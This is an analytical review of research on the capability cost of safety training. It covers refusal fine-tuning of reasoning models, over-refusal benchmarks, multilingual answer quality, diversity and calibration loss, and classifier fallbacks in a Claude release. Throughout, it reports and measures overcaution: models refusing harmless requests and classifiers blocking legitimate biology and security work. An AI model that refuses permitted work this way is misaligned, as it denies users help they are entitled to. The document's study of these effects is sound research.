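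This is good evidence that the wording of safety examples matters, but it does not establish that mismatch is the cause. Rewriting also replaced DirectRefusal's single repeated sentence with many different passages of reasoning, and their variety or length may have helped. A useful control would have another model rewrite the examples to the same length and variety. Lee and colleagues came closer to this control and found that reasoning also got worse when the training data came from a different model of similar size, which suggests that the source of the text has its own effect.

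Xie and colleagues also increased the number of original DirectRefusal training examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures appear to describe the same setting, 600 original examples, so the measurements are rough.

In both experiments, accuracy rose with the similarity between the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. This was taken as support for the mismatch explanation. But a model that can no longer solve the problems will write different answers, so the correlation would appear whatever had caused the damage. Measuring how probable the safety examples were under the original model would be more informative.

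Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. Before training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). Afterward, it answered only half. Xie and colleagues found that the trained model kept repeating stock phrases from the training data, and they use this to explain why its mathematics answers shared so few words with the original model's. If it was refusing mathematics problems, a benchmark would mark each refusal as a wrong answer.

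The amount of training may also have been excessive. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety average from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%.

### Restricting the changes to the model

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) offers a rival explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the same DirectRefusal examples but changed the training method. Full fine-tuning can alter every number in a model's weight matrices. They found that it changed the matrices in many independent directions, although earlier research suggested that refusing depends on only one or a few. They proposed that the unnecessary changes interfere with reasoning.

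They therefore used LoRA, one of the remedies that Lin and colleagues had tried. It adds a restricted change to the original matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets the size of the change. Full fine-tuning of a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix can adjust 25 million values separately. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 10,000 values.

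Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding, sampling eight answers to each question. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to the originals, although the 14-billion model dropped slightly on coding and the 8-billion model on AIME24. The same safety examples had badly damaged reasoning under full fine-tuning, so mismatched wording alone cannot be enough to cause a large alignment tax.

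However, they measured safety only on plain harmful requests, not on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Lee and colleagues also trained models on DirectRefusal with LoRA, though with a higher rank and in a different part of the network, and their results are less encouraging. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell only from 74.5% to 74.3%. But the model refused 32% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 0.8%, and still gave harmful responses to 36% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, down from 43%. The alignment tax of this training was almost entirely over-refusal, which reasoning benchmarks don't measure.

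SafeChain did even worse in these tests. It lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy by half a point and raised the model's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject, a set of plain harmful requests, from 8% to 41%.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, combines LoRA with examples written by the model itself. For each harmful request, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. They also record its normal answers to harmless requests. A separate safety model filters out unsafe responses, and the model is trained on the rest without the added instruction. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reasoning average fell from 64.9% to 64.4% and over-refusal rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, so the measured tax was close to zero. Harmful responses fell from 36% to 10% on StrongReject, but only from 53% to 29% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.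 The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost one point of reasoning accuracy and still gave harmful responses to 40% of HarmBench requests. Even allowing for the different tests, ThinkSafe left these models much less safe than DirectRefusal left s1.1-32B.

### Reinforcement learning with SAVeR²

All the experiments so far imitate example answers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead used mainly reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers. (They are a different group from the Sun, Zhang and colleagues who developed the projection method for preference training.)

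After a short warm-up on 100 example refusals, the model trains on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on whether the model recognises the danger in its reasoning, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful, safe advice. Sun, Liu and colleagues call these scores verifiable rewards, although they depend on a language model's judgement. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 90–94% of the time. A program can check the answers to mathematics and code problems.

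SAVeR² also adjusts the safety gradient, g_s, when it conflicts with the gradient for the reasoning problems, g_r:

g′ = g_s − [ min(0, g_s·g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] g_r

Suppose g_r is (1, 0). If g_s is (3, 4), the two gradients do not conflict and g_s, the safety gradient, stays unchanged. If g_s is (−3, 4), their dot product is negative and the adjusted gradient is (0, 4). The earlier projection method removes the first component in both cases.

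Sun, Liu and colleagues say this "effectively" eliminates the safety tax, but their proof shows only that very small steps do not worsen performance on the reasoning objective. Over a whole training run, their formula still allows a loss that grows with the square of the step sizes. The proof also doesn't cover skills that the reasoning problems leave out.

The table shows results for three DeepSeek reasoning models. Capability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and the other columns give the percentage of safe responses.

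| Parameters | Capability | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 → 47.39 | 32.9 → 99.4 | 56.0 → 98.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 → 64.82 | 52.1 → 99.0 | 53.2 → 98.4 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 → 73.84 | 76.7 → 100 | 56.0 → 100 |

These are the strongest combinations of safety and preserved capability among the experiments here, but the averages obscure changes on individual benchmarks. The 14-billion model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.7% to 64.6%. If Sun, Liu and colleagues used the full test, which has about 14,000 questions, the drop is far larger than chance variation would explain. The model's AIME24 score rose from 66.7% to 70% because it solved one more problem.

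The comparison also understates how much the safety training lowers reasoning scores, because the safer models received extra training on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems that the original models did not. When trained without these problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and 30.1% instead of 33.7% on a coding test where the original model had scored 39.8%. A better baseline would be a copy of the original model trained on the reasoning problems alone.

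As with LoRA, much of the tax is over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three tests, and 47.7% after SAVeR². Adding harmless requests to the training brought this down to 22.3%, while the safety average fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without the added harmless requests, so the main capability scores probably also come from that version, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests in these tests.

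### How far these experiments represent large developers

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. It concludes that existing remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. It covers papers up to June 2025, before the rewriting experiments, ThinkSafe and SAVeR². Then as now, most of the evidence came from fine-tuning small or medium-sized open models.

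Huang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model only on harmful requests and refusals, but large developers train their models differently. Safety examples made up only about 3% of the data in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's technical report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a late stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, as Wang and colleagues describe it, gives written safety policies to a reasoning model that has had no safety training and collects the reasoning it produces. Developers then use this material for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers therefore already used versions of the remedies above, including safety reasoning from a reasoning model and rewards for several goals at once.

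The 31-point loss with DirectRefusal is therefore a poor estimate of how much safety training lowers the scores of a large developer's model. It is a better guide to what can happen when someone downloads a reasoning model and crudely trains it to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Some released models combine strong reasoning with reliable refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compares 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. But the comparison does not include versions of these models without safety training, so it cannot show whether safety training weakened their reasoning.

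In the experiment closest to commercial scale, Sun, Liu and colleagues applied SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They trained it for 500 steps on 1,024 Ascend chips. On a test that examines both reasoning and answers, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share with sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, a small drop but probably not due to chance if they used the full test. They report no mathematics, coding or over-refusal results for this model, so its MMLU score cannot rule out the kinds of loss seen in the smaller models.

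## Paired comparisons of answers to harmless requests

Benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge miss most of the harm that safety training does to answers on sensitive subjects, because questions such as mathematics problems give a model no reason to refuse. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports refusal rates for two defences against jailbreaks, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either defence, the model refused on average less than 1% of the questions in three ordinary benchmarks. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model refused 12% without a defence. Self-Reminder raised this rate by 8 percentage points and RPO by 16.

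Researchers can measure this part of the alignment tax by counting the model's refusals of harmless requests. They can also compare its answers with a baseline's, which may reveal that its answers are worse even when it doesn't refuse.

### Over-refusal test sets

Yoon and colleagues illustrate XSTest with the question "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic, in categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. One prompt is a question about how to check that security cameras are working.

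OR-Bench-Hard contains the OR-Bench prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. One of them asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. Some developers would want a model to be careful with that question, so a refusal on this subset is not always a mistake.

Another language model usually scores these tests by sorting the replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer something other than what the user asked for. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal.

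The best models now refuse few of the harmless prompts in over-refusal test sets. In August 2026, Jordan gave 5,914 prompts from several of these sets to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). Jordan describes the older test sets as close to saturated, meaning they leave little room for improvement.

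Anthropic reports very low refusal rates on its own harmless prompts. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 0.08% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes 0.23% for the later Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mostly of prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic describes Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

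Models still over-refuse substantially on other tests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models from the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless boundary questions. Models in the study that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The benchmark's over-refusal scores correlated fairly well with OR-Bench's (0.78) but had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore poor evidence of a low rate on other tests.

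Refusal rates in professional work also vary between models. On the 1,490 laboratory questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 and scored zero on each. A refusal may come from a content filter outside the model rather than from the model's training. In a control test for *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, such a filter caused every refusal recorded for Anthropic models.

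### Comparing a model with its unrestricted version

Yoon and colleagues wanted to measure answer quality as well as refusals. They compared each of four open models with the same model with its refusals removed. They drew 100 English prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Including the English originals, this made 1,800 prompts and, with four models, 7,200 pairs of answers.

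GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. Its instructions were to prefer the answer that gave more of what the user asked for, and to ignore whether it complied with any safety policy. For each language, Yoon and colleagues define the cost of safety training as:

cost = probability that the judge prefers the baseline's answer

The judge could rate one answer slightly or significantly better, or rate the two as tied. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. Yoon and colleagues then converted the ratings to numbers using a weighting from Arena-Hard, another system for comparing models, and averaged them. The result is a weighted win rate, which is only loosely a probability.

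The treatment of ties determines what this win rate means. If each model gets half of every tie, then, leaving the weighting aside:

win rate = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

Two equally good models would each score 50%. Yoon and colleagues treat the safer model's win rate as 100% minus the cost, which implies that they split ties evenly. A cost of 50% then means no loss, and a cost below 50% means the judge preferred the safer model overall.

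Counting only wins would distort comparisons between languages. Suppose two equally good models tie on 40% of English prompts and 20% of Korean ones. Each would win 30% of the English comparisons and 40% of the Korean ones, a 10-point gap with no difference in quality. Ties seem more common in English. When people judged a sample of the same pairs, the person or GPT-5-mini called a tie on 41 of 98 English pairs and 24 of 98 Korean pairs.

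The table shows the cost in each language, averaged over the three test sets.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

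Only 6 of the 24 figures are above 50%. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma, the judge preferred the safer model in every language, so by this measure their alignment tax was negative. Either safety training improved their answers or removing the refusals made the baseline worse.

### Differences between languages

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers, but their figures support this for only two of the four models. The average cost in the other five languages was higher than in English by 19.3 points for Gemma and 10.9 points for Qwen2.5. It was only 0.6 points higher for Llama, and it was 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The costs for Gemma and Qwen2.5 are all below 50%, so the safer model kept its advantage over the baseline in every language, but the advantage was smaller on average outside English.

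Qwen3's figures also depend on the run. The table uses results from its non-reasoning mode. Another set of results in the same paper, possibly from the model's reasoning mode, gives an alignment tax of 41.3% in English and 47.5% in Chinese, reversing the table's order of the two languages.

Yoon and colleagues also measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, with and without its refusals. They describe a "double penalty" in many languages, where safety training gives less protection and has a higher alignment tax. The Gemma results provide little evidence of weaker protection. Safety training reduced unsafe answers by 78.4 percentage points in English and by 76.2 to 79.1 points in the other languages. The percentages are consistent with a test of 315 prompts per language, which is too few to distinguish such small differences from chance.

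The alignment tax can differ between languages even when safety training reduces unsafe answers by about the same amount. In Chinese, safety training reduced Gemma's unsafe answers by 77.5 points, nearly as much as in English, but the tax was 16.1 points higher. For Qwen2.5, the reductions were 60.0 points in Chinese and 59.4 in English, and the tax was 5.6 points higher in Chinese. These results come close to matched-safety comparisons, but they compare languages rather than methods.

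A low alignment tax can also be a bad sign. A model that doesn't recognise sensitive subjects in Korean, for example, will answer harmless requests freely but may answer harmful ones too. Yoon and colleagues give this explanation for Qwen3's lower alignment tax outside English. The Korean results fit it, with unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests compared with 6.7% in English, although that difference could be due to chance. The Arabic results don't fit, because the model gave unsafe answers to 7.0% of harmful requests, almost the same as in English, yet its alignment tax was 13 points lower than in English.

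### Losses in answers that are not refusals

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explain most of the variation in the alignment tax. Gemma refused 22% of the English prompts and 53% of the Vietnamese ones, while its baseline refused none. The alignment tax rose by almost the same amount, from 24% in English to 54% in Vietnamese.

On OR-Bench, refusals explain much less of the alignment tax. Gemma refused 1% of the English prompts and 6% of the Korean ones, and its baseline again refused none. The tax was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean. Five extra refusals per hundred prompts cannot produce a 25-point gap, so the rest must come from the quality of the answers.

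To find out what was missing, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons whenever both models had answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer was more practical or more thorough. For the question about security cameras, the safer version of Qwen2.5 listed ten checks, while the baseline listed fourteen, including alarm integration and keeping a record of the results. The judge rated the baseline's answer slightly better.

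Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses detail and factual precision. The labels alone don't establish this, because GPT-4.1 gave reasons for the judge's preference whichever model won, and the safer model often won. The judge was also instructed to reward informative answers, so informativeness was bound to be a common reason. It is hard to see why safety training would make a model leave alarm integration out of a list of camera checks. Ordinary variation between two answers could explain the omission equally well.

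### Checks on the judge and the baseline

Three volunteers, native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, each compared about 100 pairs in their own language, choosing one answer or a tie. Their choices matched GPT-5-mini's 78% of the time in English and 77% in Korean and Chinese. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.63 and 0.66.

Most disagreements between the volunteer and the judge were about whether a pair was a tie. They preferred opposite answers in only 20 of the 292 pairs. When both chose a winner, they agreed 93% of the time in English, 88% in Korean and 90% in Chinese. Because each language had only one volunteer, the study can't show how often two people would agree.

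A second judging model, GPT-5.2, gave similar results on a subset of the pairs. The average difference in alignment tax between English and Korean was 12.7 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 10.5 with GPT-5.2. Yoon and colleagues also translated answers back into English and judged them again, which changed the average alignment tax by less than one point.

Answer length affected the results. Gemma's baseline typically wrote answers about 30% shorter than the safer model's in English, but of similar length in the other languages. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the average gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 13.3 for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

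Removing a model's refusals to create the baseline may also damage its other abilities. On a collection of multilingual tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, removing refusals lowered the average score by 0.4 points for Llama, 0.9 for Qwen2.5, 3.8 for Gemma and 3.7 for Qwen3. A weaker baseline makes the alignment tax look smaller, which may explain part of Gemma's very low tax in English. It can't fully explain the differences between models, because Qwen3's score fell by about as much and its baseline still won 57.4% of the English comparisons.

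This damage also doesn't easily explain why Gemma's alignment tax was higher outside English. Removing refusals lowered its scores by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. A weaker baseline outside English should make the tax there look lower, but Yoon and colleagues found the opposite.

A second comparison used 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Qwen2.5's average gap between English and the other languages was 10.9 points on sensitive requests and −0.1 on these. Gemma's was 19.3 on sensitive requests and 6.2 on these, so about a third of its gap also appears on requests that don't trigger safety behaviour. The published results for this test give only the gaps between languages. The win rates would be more useful, because subtracting the alignment tax on ordinary requests from the tax on sensitive ones would remove much of the effect of a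 damaged baseline.

The most direct estimate comes from two small Qwen3 models that Yoon and colleagues trained themselves, one with safety examples and one without. In English, the model without safety examples had a win rate of 57.9%, about 8 points above the 50% expected if the two were equally good. In Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, its win rate was only 39.5% to 43.8%, so the judge preferred the model with safety examples. This is surprising because the safety examples were all in English, and the other model was trained on a larger number of ordinary instructions in these languages. Perhaps the safety examples contained better-written answers, which improved the model's style in every language.

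### Less varied answers

A comparison of two answers can't show whether a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Varied answers are useful for brainstorming and fiction, and when a program samples many solutions to a hard problem and keeps one that works.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this loss of diversity in seven-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries from the model trained with RLHF were much more alike, in wording and meaning, than those from a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The models did not differ meaningfully on a test of whether their summaries contradicted or implied one another, or in the researchers' initial tests on instruction following, where the answers were longer and the measures less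 suitable.

RLHF also produced better summaries, including summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training. Kirk and colleagues tried to preserve variety by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, but this reduced both quality and variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers the explanation that this penalty pushes a model towards the answers most people prefer. The paper proposes a modified penalty that makes answers more varied while preserving their quality.

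More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that much of the loss can happen before preference training. They tested versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and calculated the average distance between answers. The table shows how each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the pretrained model's. Think is the reasoning version of Olmo 3, and Instruct answers directly.

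| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples written by just two other models. For Instruct, which learned from a wider range of sources, preference training with DPO had a larger effect. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining kept 93% of the original diversity on average.

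Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt and Think 93%. But variety also fell among correct answers. In creative writing, a judging model chose the trained models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

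These losses are large, but they don't isolate the effect of safety training, because Karouzos and colleagues use the pretrained model as their baseline and very little of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data concerned safety. The loss also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

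### Less reliable confidence

Preference training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it considers 70% likely to be right, about 70% are right. A common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

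If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only 70% are right, its calibration error is 0.2. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this, because they count only correct answers. They also usually score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, which rewards guessing, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

In the best-known case, GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed with RLHF, but its calibration got worse. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), this was the first observed case of a problem that also affects other models after preference training, including those trained with DPO.

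Alignment can cause overconfidence, but so can reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in all the models it tested on mathematics, and found that this kind of training made them more overconfident. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished reasoning model would therefore overstate how much overconfidence alignment causes.

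The loss of calibration may also be reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes a further round of fine-tuning that restores it without lowering performance. For a developer that uses this method, the alignment tax would be the extra training rather than a lasting loss of calibration.

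## Independent tests of a model sold with its safeguards on

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that stop it from answering many questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also gave a small group of approved partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Comparing the two would be close to an ideal test of deployment safeguards, because they differ only in their safeguards. But the companies that publish independent benchmark scores only had access to Fable 5, so they could count how often the safeguards intervened but couldn't see what Mythos 5 would have answered.

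### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the new classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. The API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on fallback there too.

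Anthropic said at launch that its cautiously tuned safeguards would catch some harmless requests. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a larger performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax.

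Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, to help it detect attacks and reduce false alarms. Benchmark scores don't measure this drawback of the safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning problems secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms.

### Scoring rules for flagged tasks

Most outside testers used the API, so they had to decide how to score a flagged task, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains. They could count the fallback model's answer, count the task as a failure, or leave it out. Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the other tasks, and b the accuracy of the fallback model on the flagged ones. Then:

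score with fallback = (1 − f)a + fb

score with refusals as failures = (1 − f)a

score without the flagged tasks = a

The score with fallback reflects what users of Anthropic's apps get, while the score that counts refusals as failures reflects what API users get without fallback. A score that leaves out the flagged tasks covers only Fable 5's own answers, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full test.

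Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, turned fallback on for its main results. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives launch scores of 75.15% on the company's overall index and 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The Batch's article gives the index score as 75.14% and reports that it fell only to 74.92% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The GPQA score fell to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th.

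The gap between the two GPQA scores is fb, or 37.6 points. If Opus 4.8 answered about 93% of the flagged questions correctly, the classifiers flagged about 40% of the test. On the overall index, fb was 0.2 points, so the classifiers flagged very few of the tasks that Opus 4.8 could solve.

Anthropic reports a GPQA score of 94.1% for Mythos 5. Against that baseline, Fable 5's alignment tax on GPQA was about 1 point with fallback and 39 points when refusals counted as failures. The 1-point difference is too small to trust because Anthropic and Vals AI use different test procedures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands, Anthropic measured 84.3% for Fable 5 and Vals AI measured 80.5%, both with fallback.

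For the next version, Fable 5.1, Vals AI published enough detail to calculate all three scores on two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench. "SRE" presumably stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models, and its stricter score counts a task as failed if either one contributed.

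| Test | Tasks with fallback | Score without those tasks | Score with fallback | Score with those tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 86.5% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 41.8% | 22.9% | 10.7% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, but only 32 of the 195 that involved a fallback model. The fallback models may have been much worse at this work, or the classifiers may have flagged the harder tasks. Only a run of the unrestricted model on the same tasks could tell these explanations apart.

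### Why the flag rate depends on the subject

Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. A test's overall flag rate therefore depends mostly on what share of its questions are about these subjects. If a classifier flags 90% of biology questions and 1% of all others, it will flag 4.6% of the questions on a test that is 4% biology and 36.6% on a test that is 40% biology.

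Artificial Analysis (2026), which had helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The index combines ten tests, including coding, customer service and science. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9, which included the fallback answers.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 9% of tasks. This probably had a small effect on the score. In Anthropic's own tests without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%. If Mythos 5 had the same 9.2-point lead on the flagged questions, sending them to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about 0.8 points (0.09 × 9.2). The drop would be larger if the classifiers mainly flagged questions on which Mythos 5 had a larger lead.

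Fable 5 had a much higher refusal rate on Agents' Last Exam, which Snorkel AI, one of its funders, describes as a test of long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, including science tasks that its classifiers labelled as cybersecurity or biology. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8, for a combined pass rate of 22.0%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, the combined rate would be 21.0%, while a rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. Perhaps the evaluators counted refusals and fallbacks differently.

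The flagged tasks in Agents' Last Exam do not seem to have been unusually hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 appears to have handled alone. The lower pass rate on the flagged tasks is therefore more likely to come from the switch to a weaker model, although a five-point difference on a test like this could be chance.

ProgramBench is an extreme case because it involves rebuilding a program from its compiled version, and the cybersecurity classifiers block tasks like this. Anthropic reports 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, but no separate score for Fable 5. The alignment tax would be about 5 points if every task fell back to Opus 4.8, but it would be Mythos 5's entire score if refusals counted as failures.

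### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5

Outside testers could not use Mythos 5, so the only direct comparisons come from Anthropic. Anthropic's scores for Fable 5 include fallback to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
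| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The alignment tax was at most half a point on the first three tests and 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench, where 20.9% of the attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. If the attempts without fallback did equally well in both versions, those with fallback must have scored about 18 points lower on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209), much more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Mythos 5 may have a larger lead on the flagged tasks, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Chance may also contribute, since each score comes from only 445 attempts at 89 tasks.

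These comparisons measure only the effect of the additional classifiers, because Mythos 5 had already gone through Anthropic's training on how Claude should behave.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Mythos 5 is the wrong model to compare Fable 5 with, because Anthropic was never going to sell it to everyone. For most customers, the alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus 4.8 all the time. Compared with that, Fable 5 was a gain, including 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. This is a good argument about whether customers were better off, but the alignment tax remains, and it matters to a biologist who could get better answers from a competitor's less restricted model.

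### Flags per request and per session

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is hard to compare with the testers' rates, because a session can contain one request or hundreds. If each request has a probability q of being flagged, independently of the others, then for a session of n requests:

probability of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − q)^n

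Suppose q, the chance that a request is flagged, is 0.1%. Someone who asks a single question per session would then see the safeguards in 0.1% of sessions, while someone who gives the model long tasks of 100 requests would see them in 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Similarly, if 5% of sessions are flagged, the classifiers could be flagging 5% of requests in one-request sessions or 0.05% in sessions of 100.

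Flags are probably not independent, because the requests in a session are usually about the same subject. A virologist, for example, may trigger the classifiers all day. For the same average q, this clustering means that fewer sessions contain a flag. In sessions of 100 requests, a q of 0.1% produces an average of one flag per ten sessions. If flags always came in groups of ten in the same session, only 1% of sessions would contain any, compared with 9.5% if flags were independent. The affected users would be interrupted repeatedly, which an average over all sessions would hide.

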